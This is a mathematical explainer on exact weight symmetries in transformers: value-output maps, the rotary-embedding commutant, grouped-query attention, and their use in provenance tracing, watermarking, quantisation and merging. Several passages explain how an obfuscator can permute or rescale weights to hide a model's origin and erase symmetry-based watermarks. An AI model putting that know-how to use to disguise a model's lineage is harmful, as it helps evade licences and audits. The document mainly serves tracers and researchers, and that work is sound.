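# How rotary embeddings, LayerNorm and gated MLPs limit the exact weight symmetries of transformers

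## What is an exact weight symmetry, and why does it matter for tracing a model's origin?

A transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all large language models. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a typical open model has billions of them, stored as matrices. The weights determine the function that the model computes, but different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the stored file but leaves the model's behavior exactly the same.

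An exact weight symmetry is an invertible change to a model's weights that leaves its output the same for every input, in exact arithmetic. That is, f(T(θ), x) = f(θ, x), where θ is the weights, x the input and T the change. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, treat this as the strictest kind of symmetry, since weaker kinds preserve only the training loss, or the output on some of the data. Their definition also requires the equation to hold for every θ, which makes the symmetry a property of the architecture. A particular model may have additional symmetries that depend on its weights, which *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls accidental. For example, if a neuron never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value.

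### Inside one transformer block

A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of d numbers, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow as sharing a residual stream. For each token, the stream holds a d-dimensional vector equal to the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Each layer uses reading matrices to take its input from the stream and writing matrices to add its output back.

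A block consists of an attention layer and then a feed-forward layer, with a normalisation in front of each. If z is the stream on entry, the block computes

h = z + Attention(Norm(z)), and then z_next = h + FeedForward(Norm(h)).

After the last block, one more normalisation and one more reading matrix produce the scores for the next token.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, each with three reading matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V of size d_h × d and one writing matrix W_O of size d × d_h. The head dimension d_h is often 64 or 128, while d can reach tens of thousands. Each head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i from the normalised vector x_i of token i. The dot product of q_i with k_j, divided by √d_h, scores how much token i should draw on token j. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights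 A_ij that sum to one over j, and the head adds W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j to the stream of token i. The heads run in parallel and their outputs add up.

Most current language models encode word order with a rotary embedding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with token position. The rotation happens after the query and key projections and before the dot product.

The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Its older form is W_2 act(W_1 x), where act is a function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The gated form, now common in language models, has three matrices: y = W_down(act(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gate and up matrices map the residual stream to d_ff hidden neurons, and the down matrix maps those neurons back to the stream.

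LayerNorm subtracts the average of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and the bias, and divides by the root mean square rather than the standard deviation.

### The cancellation principle

When two matrices are applied in sequence with nothing between them, the output is y = W_2 W_1 x. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W_1 with S W_1 and W_2 with W_2 S⁻¹ leaves y unchanged, because S⁻¹ and S cancel in the new product W_2 S⁻¹ S W_1.

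If a function σ is applied between the two matrices, the changed network computes W_2 S⁻¹ σ(S W_1 x). Because σ separates S from S⁻¹, the two don't generally cancel. Zhao and colleagues state the general condition that if σ(Sz) = ρ(S)σ(z) for every z, where ρ(S) is an invertible matrix that depends on S, then replacing W_1 with S W_1 and W_2 with W_2 ρ(S)⁻¹ is an exact symmetry. In the simplest cases ρ(S) is S itself, but it can differ. For example, if σ squares its input, scaling the input by 3 scales the output by 9, so W_2 has to be divided by 9.

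The exact symmetries therefore depend on which matrices can pass through the operation between the two weight matrices. Positive factors can pass through ReLU, since ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z), but sign changes cannot, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). Tanh allows sign changes but not positive rescaling. Any activation that treats all neurons alike allows reordering, which explains the neuron swap above.

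A transformer has several such pairs, with different obstacles between the matrices. The query and key matrices have the rotary embedding between them. A normalisation lies between each matrix that writes to the residual stream and the later matrices that read from it. In the gated MLP, an activation and a coordinatewise product separate the gate and up matrices from the down matrix. Only the value and output matrices have just a weighted average between them.

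### The value-output pair

An attention head's value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, have an exact symmetry. The head's output for token i is W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j. Because the attention weights A_ij are scalars, this equals Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j, so the output depends on the two matrices only through their product W_O W_V. Replacing W_V with S W_V and W_O with W_O S⁻¹, where S is any invertible d_h × d_h matrix, therefore leaves the head's output and everything downstream unchanged. If the value projection has a bias, S must multiply that too.

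A case small enough to check by hand has d = d_h = 2 and two tokens, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1). The head gives them attention weights 3/4 and 1/4. Let S have rows (1, −1) and (−2, 1), so S⁻¹ has rows (−1, −1) and (−2, −1).

| Quantity | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| W_V, row by row | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (−2, −3) |
| W_O, row by row | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (−1, −1), (−3, −2) |
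| Value of token 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Value of token 2 | (2, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Weighted average of the values | (1.25, 0.25) | (1, −2.25) |
| Product W_O W_V, row by row | (1, 2), (1, 3) | (1, 2), (1, 3) |
| Output of the head | (1.25, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.5) |

The intermediate values all differ, but the output is the same. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two sets of weights are, ranges from 1 for matrices that differ only by a positive factor to −1 for exact opposites. It is exactly 0 between the old and new W_V, as one would expect for unrelated matrices, and about −0.89 between the old and new W_O.

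*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this freedom does not depend on how the model encodes position. A rotary embedding changes the attention weights A_ij, but the argument holds for any A_ij.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that heads have no freedom beyond that described above, for an attention layer without rotary embeddings and under mild conditions. Two sets of weights give the same output on every input exactly when three kinds of change connect them: an invertible matrix for each value-output pair, another for each query-key pair, and a reordering of the heads. The conditions are that the head dimension does not exceed d, that the products W_O W_V and W_Qᵀ W_K have the highest rank their size allows, and that no two heads in a layer share the same query-key product. Random initialisation practically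 guarantees these conditions.

The proof first shows that heads with different query-key products cannot reproduce or cancel one another's outputs, so two layers with the same total output must match head by head. If two heads attended identically, only the sum of their value-output products would matter, and the individual products could change as long as the sum did not. Now suppose that W_O W_V = W_O′ W_V′ for a matching pair of heads, and that both products have rank d_h. The columns of W_O and W_O′ then span the same d_h-dimensional space, so W_O′ = W_O S⁻¹ for some invertible S, and therefore W_V′ = S W_V.

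Papers do not all agree on the symmetries of the query-key pair. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows every invertible matrix for values and outputs but only rotations and reflections for queries and keys, because it applies the same matrix to both W_Q and W_K. If W_Q instead becomes S W_Q and W_K becomes (Sᵀ)⁻¹ W_K, the dot product stays the same for any invertible S, as long as no rotary embedding is applied before it.

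### Four groups of matrices

Applying two exact symmetries in turn gives a third, and every symmetry has an inverse, so the symmetries of an architecture form a group. Four groups of n × n matrices describe most of a transformer's exact symmetries. The dimension of each group is its number of free continuous parameters.

| Group | What its matrices do | Free parameters | For n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
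| Permutations | Reorder the coordinates | 0, but n! separate choices | 0 |
| Positive scalings | Multiply each coordinate by its own positive factor | n | 128 |
| Orthogonal matrices | Rotate and reflect, keeping lengths and angles | n(n − 1)/2 | 8,128 |
| All invertible matrices | Change coordinates in any way that one can undo | n² | 16,384 |

The orthogonal count comes from the condition SᵀS = I, which imposes n(n + 1)/2 independent equations on n² entries. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, and the last group contains the other three. A zero in the third column means that one permutation cannot change gradually into another within the group. Permutations still offer many ways to disguise a model's origin, since the number of permutations of 128 elements, 128!, has more than 200 digits.

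Where a symmetry acts matters as well as how large it is. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, notes that the matrix S for a head is internal to that head, so one can choose it separately for every head in every layer. In the residual stream, however, each layer adds its output to what is already there, so all layers have to use the same coordinates. Relabelling those coordinates is therefore a single choice for the whole model, and it must be carried through every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. A full invariant is a quantity computed from the weights that no exact weight symmetry of the architecture can change. The product W_O W_V does not depend on S, but it is not a full invariant because relabelling the stream shuffles its rows and columns.

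### Weights as evidence of origin

Fine-tuning somebody else's large model costs much less than training one from scratch. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *AWM* (2025) both describe how some developers have claimed to train their own models when they had wrapped or fine-tuned an existing one. Owners want to enforce their licences, and outside auditors may want to know which open models descend from which. If both sets of weights are public, or an auditor has access to them, comparing the two is an obvious check. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used such a comparison to confirm that the leaked Miqu-70B model derives from Llama 2-70B.

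These comparisons have already led to public disputes. In July 2025, Huawei denied that its Pangu Pro MoE model came from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, The Decoder reported, after an analysis posted on GitHub found strong similarities in the attention parameters. Around the turn of 2026, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI accused a rival, Upstage, of building its Solar Open 100B on a Chinese model. According to KoreaTechDesk, he cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters. Upstage's chief executive responded with training logs and checkpoints and called the similarity a statistical illusion, Digital Today reported. There is good mathematical reason to distrust the 96.8% figure, since two lists of positive numbers have a cosine near 1 whenever each list clusters tightly around a single value, whatever their history, and normalisation gains can easily look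 like that.

People also try to identify the hardware behind a model from its weights. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* matched traces of the initial random values in six Chinese models to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. The match identifies the hardware that created the initial weights, which suggests but doesn't prove that the same hardware did the training. Claims like this could also matter to governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of agreements on AI can depend on whether anyone can verify them.

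An obfuscator is someone who changes a model's weights to hide which model it was derived from. Exact symmetries suit this purpose because the disguised model performs exactly as well as the original. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed using symmetries to trace leaks instead. A provider would apply a different symmetry to each customer's copy, so that a leaked copy would reveal who leaked it. They concede that a customer who knows the method can erase the mark by applying other symmetries. Doing so requires no data or training. In their timings, permuting a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.5 seconds. The slowest change they timed, to the query and key matrices of a 70-billion-parameter model, took 106 seconds.

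A naive comparison measures how similar the corresponding entries in the two files are. This fails for the value matrix in the table above. *FNF* (2026) describes permutation and scaling as effective ways to disguise a model against direct weight comparison, and *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds multiplication by invertible matrices to these attacks. The Blackwell analysis presumably has the same weakness, since it looks for a predicted pattern in individual stored numbers, and a developer who mixed the coordinates before release would have made that pattern much harder to find.

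Someone tracing a model can compare invariants instead of raw weights, but they need the right list of symmetries. An obfuscator can use a symmetry missing from the list to change a supposed invariant, while a list that is too long makes the tracer discard evidence that no obfuscator could have changed. The right list depends on the architecture. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) names rotary embeddings, normalisation of queries and keys, and the placement of normalisation layers among the factors that determine which weight changes remain available.

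### Exact symmetries and ordinary modifications

Work on tracing, such as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), often groups permutation with fine-tuning, pruning (setting some weights to zero or removing parts of the network) and quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits). This makes sense from the owner's point of view, because all four can hide a relationship between models. Mathematically, however, fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation change the function, usually by a little, and pushing them further worsens the model's performance. An exact symmetry such as permutation leaves the function unchanged, apart from rounding error, however far it moves the weights.

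Fine-tuning tends to keep each weight near its old value and in its old place, while shuffling a model's neurons moves weights without changing any output. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) found that between 96.2% and 100% of residual-stream coordinates kept their original slots across families of models descended from the same Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill bases. Zhu and colleagues could still link Llemma to Llama 2 after fine-tuning on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own training budget, but their simpler tests relied on hidden neurons staying in order. An adversary can therefore defeat those tests by shuffling a model's neurons after fine-tuning it.

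## Which changes to query and key weights survive rotary embeddings?

Without a rotary embedding, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀ W_K leaves an attention head's dot products unchanged for any invertible d_h × d_h matrix M, because M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Mᵀ and the two cancel. A rotary embedding puts a rotation between Mᵀ and M⁻ᵀ, so for most choices of M they no longer cancel.

### The commuting condition

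A rotary embedding splits the d_h coordinates of each query and key into d_h/2 pairs, called rotary planes. In plane j, it rotates the vector of the token at position m by the angle mθ_j. The fixed frequencies are θ_j = base^(−2j/d_h) for j = 0, 1, …, d_h/2 − 1, where the base is often 10,000. With that base and d_h = 128, the rotation advances by one radian per token in the fastest plane and takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn in the slowest.

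Let R(m) be the d_h × d_h matrix that performs all these rotations for position m. The attention logit, which is the score before the softmax, is then

(R(m) W_Q x_m)ᵀ (R(n) W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ R(n − m) W_K x_n

for a query at position m and a key at position n, leaving out the constant factor 1/√d_h. The two rotations merge into one because turning back by mθ_j and then forward by nθ_j is a turn by (n − m)θ_j. The logit therefore depends on the positions only through the offset n − m, which is the point of the design.

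The change of weights replaces R(n − m) with Mᵀ R(n − m) M⁻ᵀ. An exact symmetry must preserve the logit for all inputs and all weights, so Mᵀ R(Δ) M⁻ᵀ = R(Δ) must hold at every offset Δ. Multiplying on the right by Mᵀ gives Mᵀ R(Δ) = R(Δ) Mᵀ, and transposing both sides gives R(−Δ) M = M R(−Δ). So M must commute with every rotation the embedding applies. *MEROTUNE* (Faroz, 2026), a paper on merging models, derives the same condition. Checking R(1) is enough, because R(Δ) is R(1) to the power Δ, and a matrix that commutes with R(1) commutes with all its powers.

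The matrices M that leave the attention logits unchanged are those that commute with every rotary rotation, and they form the commutant of those rotations. One example is R(5), the rotation for position five. If M is R(5), then M⁻ᵀ is also R(5), and multiplying both the query and key weights by it has the same effect as moving every token five positions along. The logits stay the same because they depend on position only through the offsets between tokens.

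### Inside one rotary plane

Consider a single plane with rotation angle θ, and let M have rows (p, s) and (r, t). The rotation has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Comparing the top-left entries of M R(θ) and R(θ) M gives (s + r) sin θ = 0, and comparing the top-right entries gives (t − p) sin θ = 0. The bottom row repeats these two equations. Since every θ_j lies between 0 and 1 radian, sin θ is not zero, so s = −r and t = p. The matrix must have rows (a, −b) and (b, a), or in other words

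M = aI + bJ,

where J is the quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Conversely, every matrix of this form commutes with every rotation of the plane.

The matrix aI + bJ rotates a vector and scales it by √(a² + b²), so it is invertible unless a and b are both zero. Because J² = −I, these matrices multiply like the complex numbers a + bi.

Reflections do not survive rotary embeddings. The reflection with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) has t = −p, and multiplying R(θ) by it on both sides gives R(−θ). A head with this reflection in one plane would, in that plane, treat a token five places back as if it were five places ahead.

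### Between planes of different frequency

M could also mix coordinates from different planes. Let N be the 2 × 2 block of M that takes input from plane k and adds to plane j. Commuting with R(1) requires N R(θ_k) = R(θ_j) N, where R(θ) now stands for a single 2 × 2 rotation. The same must hold for the opposite rotations, N R(−θ_k) = R(−θ_j) N. Since R(θ) + R(−θ) = 2 cos θ · I, adding the two equations leaves

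2 cos θ_k · N = 2 cos θ_j · N.

If the cosines differ, N must be zero. They always differ here because the frequencies are distinct and cosine never repeats a value between 0 and 1 radian. Faroz reaches the same result by treating each plane as the complex numbers.

The argument requires only that the frequencies are distinct and lie in that range, so the choice of base does not affect the commutant. Position interpolation, which slows all the rotations by a common factor so that a model can handle longer texts, does not affect it either.

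### What remains

For d_h = 128, each head has 64 planes with two free parameters each, so rotary embeddings reduce the freedom in its query and key weights from 16,384 parameters to 128. Swapping whole heads is still an exact symmetry, because all heads in a layer use the same frequencies. If the query and key projections have biases, the model adds them before rotating, so M and M⁻ᵀ must multiply the biases too.

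Applying such a change requires knowing which coordinates form a plane. Mathematical papers usually pair neighbouring coordinates, but Faroz notes that the Hugging Face implementation, which Qwen2.5 follows, pairs coordinate j with j + d_h/2. For d_h = 128, the first row of W_Q is therefore paired with the 65th, and rotating the first and second rows into each other would damage the model.

Even 128 parameters are enough to make a naive comparison of weights fail. If M applies a quarter turn in every plane, the new W_Q has a cosine similarity of exactly zero with the old one, whatever the weights are, because Mᵀ = −M and so the products of corresponding entries sum to zero. The same is true of W_K, since M⁻ᵀ = M for a quarter turn.

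Each plane can also be scaled by a different factor, so the angle between two queries can change without changing what the model computes. Take a head with two planes and the queries (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), which are perpendicular. Doubling the first plane of the queries turns them into (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine of 0.6, and halving the first plane of the keys leaves every logit unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the angles interpretability researchers measure between queries or between keys reflect the particular choice of weights rather than the function, with or without a rotary embedding.

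The correction for a whole head can become ill-conditioned, meaning that it stretches some directions far more than others, because one plane can grow a thousandfold while another shrinks. Faroz observes that each block stretches all directions equally and concludes that this can never happen, but equal stretching within each block rules it out only within a plane.

### A worked example

For a query q = (1, 0) and key k = (0, 1) in one plane, the logit at relative angle φ is qᵀR(φ)k = −sin φ. The table lists the logit at relative angles of 0, 30 and 90 degrees for each of three changes.

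| Change M, row by row | New query | New key | Logit at 0° | Logit at 30° | Logit at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Unequal scaling: (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Reflection: (1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Quarter turn, doubled: (0, −2), (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

At offset zero, every change preserves the attention score, since R(0) is the identity and Mᵀ cancels M⁻ᵀ. The scaling and the reflection alter the score only when the tokens are at different positions. The doubled quarter turn is 0·I + 2J, which belongs to the commutant, so it preserves the score at every angle even though it changes both the query and key vectors.

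Comparing the product W_QᵀW_K before and after a change is therefore not a valid test for a rotary model, because every invertible M preserves that product, including those that change the attention scores.

The size of the error from an invalid M depends on the rotary plane it changes. With d_h = 128 and a base of 10,000, the slowest plane turns by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens. Scaling that plane's two coordinates unequally would change the logits of a short text only slightly, so someone testing the modified model on short prompts could easily mistake the change for an exact symmetry.

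### Reflections and unequal scalings in quantisation

Quantisation researchers need exact symmetries for a different reason. Rounding to four bits works badly when a few values are far larger than the rest, so they look for changes that even out the values before rounding without altering the model's function. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) folds such a change into the query and key weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. The change is a scaled 2 × 2 rotation in each rotary plane, and matrices of this form make up exactly the commutant of the rotary rotations.

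Their theorem, however, is too broad. It allows each 2 × 2 block to be any element of O(2), which contains reflections as well as rotations. In the appendix, they treat every block as a rotation in the proof, then correctly remark that reflections do not commute with rotations, as the third row of the table confirms. The theorem holds if O(2) is replaced with the group of rotations. Their formula for several heads is also too broad. It gives the scaling vector one entry per coordinate, which read literally would allow the unequal scaling in the table, but the proof needs one scale per plane.

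van Breugel and colleagues point out that the OmniQuant paper, which describes an earlier quantisation method, claims that one can merge a separate scale for each query and key coordinate into the weights. This works for position encodings that the model adds to its input but not for rotary ones. OSTQuant, another quantisation method, includes a scaling before the rotary embedding that fails for the same reason.

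### Why no further symmetry exists

The commutant contains every M that preserves the attention scores when W_K changes by exactly M⁻ᵀ. This does not rule out other symmetries, such as one that alters several heads together or ties the queries to the values. Ruling those out requires a completeness theorem.

For attention without position encodings, the 2024 theorem from *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* already settles the matter, provided that the matrices have full rank and no two heads share a query-key product. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, extend this to rotary attention. Write A(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K for the matrix that determines a head's logits at offset Δ. Their theorem assumes that:

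- all four weight matrices of every head have rank d_h, and d is larger than d_h;
- A(Δ) is nonzero at every offset, counting only its symmetric part at offset zero;
- no two heads in the same layer have the same A(Δ) at all offsets.

If two rotary attention layers meet these conditions and give the same output on every input, they have the same number of heads. Their weights differ only by a reordering of the heads, a commutant matrix for each query-key pair and an invertible matrix for each value-output pair.

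These assumptions are mild, since randomly chosen weights meet all three with probability one. At offset zero, the query and key come from the same token x, so the score xᵀAx depends only on the symmetric part of A. Full rank already makes A(Δ) nonzero at all other offsets, so the second condition excludes only heads whose product W_QᵀW_K is exactly antisymmetric. The third condition is weaker than its counterpart for plain attention, because two heads need to differ at only one offset.

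Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, also find the full invertible group for standard attention and the commutant for rotary attention. They too assume full rank, but instead of distinct heads they require "head-wise attention controllability", which presumably means that suitable inputs can steer each head's attention separately. Their experiments used GPT-2 models, which have no rotary embedding, so the results support the theorem for standard attention more than the one for rotary attention.

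The proof by Tran and colleagues has two halves, and the first shows that heads must match one by one. If two layers always give the same output, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. Each softmax in that layer is a fraction whose denominator is a sum of exponentials. Multiplying by all the denominators leaves a sum in which each term is a linear polynomial times the exponential of a polynomial in the inputs.

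Exponentials of this kind cannot cancel each other unless their exponents agree up to a constant. For example, if f and g are polynomials and f(x)eˣ + g(x)e²ˣ is zero everywhere, then f and g are both zero. The terms must therefore cancel within groups that share an exponent. A combinatorial argument then shows that if all the heads have different attention matrices A(Δ), one of them must have a value-output product of zero. Removing that head and repeating the argument shows that all the products are zero. Full rank rules this out, so each head in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same A(Δ) at every offset and the same value-output product.

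It remains to find which query and key matrices produce the same A(Δ). Let Q_j and K_j be the two rows of W_Q and of W_K that belong to plane j. Then

A(Δ) = Σ_j [cos(Δθ_j) Q_jᵀK_j + sin(Δθ_j) Q_jᵀJK_j].

As Δ varies, this is a sum of waves with different frequencies, and no wave is a combination of the others. If two heads have the same sum at every offset, they must therefore have the same Q_jᵀK_j and Q_jᵀJK_j for each plane. In exact arithmetic, d_h consecutive offsets are enough to separate the waves, so any model that reads a few hundred tokens has enough offsets.

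Both Q_j and K_j have rank 2. If the products Q_jᵀK_j are equal, then the partner's rows are UQ_j and U⁻ᵀK_j for some invertible 2 × 2 matrix U, by the same reasoning as for values and outputs. If the products Q_jᵀJK_j are also equal, then UᵀJU⁻ᵀ = J, so U commutes with the quarter turn J and must have the form aI + bJ.

For somebody tracing a model, the 64 pairs of products in this proof are more informative than the single product W_QᵀW_K, which is the sum of all the Q_jᵀK_j. No query-key symmetry of a rotary head can change any of the paired products, although relabelling the residual stream permutes their rows and columns.

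These theorems describe one attention layer that can receive any sequence of real vectors. In a full model, normalisation restricts the layer's inputs, and later layers might undo what the layer does. Tran and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet characterised the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Wang and Wang claim that the symmetry group of the whole model is the product of the groups of its layers. That product leaves out reordering the coordinates of the residual stream, which changes every layer at once, so it cannot contain all the exact weight symmetries. It is better read as a list of the changes available inside attention heads.

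Tran and colleagues also argue that rotary embeddings have become popular because a rotary layer has fewer redundant weights and so represents a strictly larger class of functions. This is right in terms of dimension, since a head with d_h = 128 loses 16,256 redundant parameters and gains as many that affect the output. But the larger class does not contain the smaller one. A plain head has the same A(Δ) at every offset, while a rotary head's A(Δ) is a sum of waves with nonzero frequencies, which can be constant only if it is zero. No rotary head can therefore reproduce a plain head whose A(Δ) is nonzero. Counting symmetries also doesn't show whether the extra dimensions help a model learn.

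### Encodings that the model adds to its input

The original transformer encoded position differently. It added a fixed vector p_m, made of sines and cosines of the position m, to the embedding of each token. An attention layer that receives x_m + p_m computes the logit

(x_m + p_m)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (x_n + p_n).

Position now enters through the input vectors at either end of the product, so W_Qᵀ and W_K are still adjacent. Any invertible matrix M therefore cancels between them, just as it does without position encodings.

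Adding position vectors creates no new symmetry either. Tran and colleagues observe that the addition is a reversible map on input sequences, since the layer can be fed any sequence y by choosing x_m = y_m − p_m. Two layers that give the same outputs on all inputs with the encoding added must therefore also do so without it, so the plain completeness theorem applies unchanged. The argument doesn't depend on the sines and cosines, so it also holds for the learned position vectors in GPT-2 and BERT once training has fixed them.

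Rotary embeddings also remove a symmetry of the key bias, though the theorems above don't cover biases. In plain attention, adding a vector b to every key adds qᵀb to all the logits of a given query q. Adding the same constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so the key bias can take any value without affecting the model's output. With a rotary embedding, the added amount is qᵀR(n − m)b, which varies with the key's position, so the model's output does depend on b.

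### A dispute over model merging

Merging two models means combining their weights, usually by averaging, to try to get one model with the abilities of both. Averaging works badly when the models store similar computations in different coordinates, so researchers first align them using exact symmetries. They often judge the result by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

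In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) align pairs of independently trained models with up to about 7 billion parameters. They learn a separate set of transformations for each model, chosen to lower the loss of models interpolated between the two. They allow any invertible matrix for queries and keys.

Faroz objects that this is not exact for models with rotary embeddings, which include most of the language models they merged. A matrix outside the commutant changes how a model responds to relative position, even before any averaging. Faroz instead proposes MeRoTune, which learns only commutant matrices. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it has 7,168 trainable parameters in total.

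Faroz's mathematics is right, apart from one overstatement. Faroz claims that a matrix chosen without the constraint cancels only if it is a multiple of the identity, but the paper's own proposition allows a separate scaled rotation in every plane. The paper's description of Li and Shen also needs a qualification. Right after deriving the query-key and value-output symmetries, Li and Shen add that positional encodings such as RoPE "can further restrict these symmetries", and they list reduced symmetry in some architectures among their method's limitations. They don't give the restricted form, however, so a reader who applied their query-key formula as written to a rotary model would break the model.

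This problem may or may not have affected Li and Shen's experiments. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better, at both ends of the line between the models, before and after alignment. The models are not averaged at the ends, so any change in performance there must come from the transformations.

| Pair of models | First model, before and after | Second model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
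| 1.8-billion-parameter pair with the LLaMA architecture | 15.71, 15.71 | 15.01, 15.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.43, 13.22 | 13.03, 12.98 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.80, 10.83 | 11.45, 11.61 |

An arbitrary invertible matrix in every head would have broken these models. For queries and keys at least, the transformations that Li and Shen applied must therefore have been close to the commutant or to the identity. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic might explain the small shifts for Pythia and OLMo, but so might a slight violation of the rotary constraint. The test is also weaker than it looks, because Li and Shen used sequences of 512 tokens. With a base of 10,000, about a third of the rotary planes turn by less than one radian over that length, so errors in those planes would have had limited effect.

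Another of their experiments fits the idea that rotary embeddings leave little freedom to transform query and key weights. Switching off the query-key transformation raised the loss barrier from 0.82 to 0.97 for ViT-Base, an image model without rotary embeddings. For Pythia-160M, which has them, the barrier stayed at 0.18.

Faroz's further warning that the training loss cannot reveal the distortion seems too strong. Li and Shen trained on the language-modelling loss of the merged model, with its rotary embedding in place, and sampled points along the whole line between the two models. If a transformation damaged attention, the loss would rise and training would counteract the damage, even though the loss would not identify the cause.

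Faroz merges two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and compares the result with TIES and DARE-TIES, merging methods that do not align coordinates. This comparison does not measure how much the constraint matters. A direct test would be to train constrained and unconstrained matrices on the same pair of rotary models, then compare each transformed model with its original on long texts before merging.

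The constraint also makes alignment easier to compute. Tran and colleagues show that finding the commutant matrix that best aligns two heads splits into d_h/2 independent problems, one for each plane, each of which reduces to a search over a single positive number. They tested their alignment method on small six-layer image and text classifiers, retraining only the first attention layer from different starting points. The method cut the loss barrier to 7–12% of its value under plain averaging, for both rotary and non-rotary models, though part of the gain comes from also aligning heads, values and outputs. Someone tracing a model could use the same search to undo an obfuscator's changes to the queries and keys, if the residual stream still has its original coordinates.

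## How do other attention design choices change the query-key freedom?

The count of 128 free parameters per rotary head holds when each query head has its own key head, the embedding rotates every coordinate, and nothing else acts on the queries and keys before their dot product. Most recent open models break at least one of these conditions.

### Grouped queries

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. This saves memory, because a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key heads, so four query heads share each key head.

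Replacing a shared key matrix W_K with M⁻ᵀ W_K requires a correction M_i for each query head i in the group, with M_iᵀ R(Δ) M⁻ᵀ = R(Δ) at every offset Δ. The rotation is the identity at offset zero, so M_i must equal M. Each key head therefore has one commutant matrix, repeated across the query heads that share that key head. The Llama layer has 8 × 128 = 1,024 free query-key parameters, compared with 4,096 if it had 32 separate key heads. Values follow the same rule, with one invertible matrix S per value head.

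*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) states this rule for orthogonal matrices in attention without a rotary embedding. In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) add the rotary constraint and find one free angle per plane. They consider only rotations, so they don't count the scale of each plane. They wanted to even out activations before quantisation, but judged the angles too few to be worth using.

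The completeness theorem of Tran and colleagues also applies to grouped queries. A grouped layer is an ordinary multi-head layer in which some heads have equal key matrices, and the theorem allows this as long as their query matrices differ. By the theorem, each head i can be transformed by its own matrix M_i. Heads within a group must still have equal key matrices after the change, so M_i⁻ᵀ W_K must be the same for every i in the group. Since W_K has full rank, the M_i within a group are all equal.

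Grouping also restricts the reordering of heads. Query heads can swap places within their group, and whole groups can swap places, but a query head generally can't move to a different key. For 32 heads in 8 groups of four, grouping reduces the number of orderings from about 10³⁵ to about 4 × 10¹⁵. It also gives a tracer a new quantity to compare, the ratio between the row norms of two query heads in the same group in a given plane. No query-key symmetry can change this ratio, because M scales the plane by the same factor in every query head of the group.

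Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, tested the simplest change for grouped queries, which multiplies the queries by a factor and divides their shared key by it. The 123.8-million-parameter model had grouped queries and rotary embeddings, and Kim rescaled its value-output and feed-forward pairs in the same way. The validation loss barely changed, as expected under an exact symmetry. But when training resumed from the rescaled weights, the final perplexity was 3.78 higher than in the control run, because standard optimisers don't adjust their steps to the new scales. An obfuscator who plans to fine-tune the disguised model would do better to avoid extreme scales.

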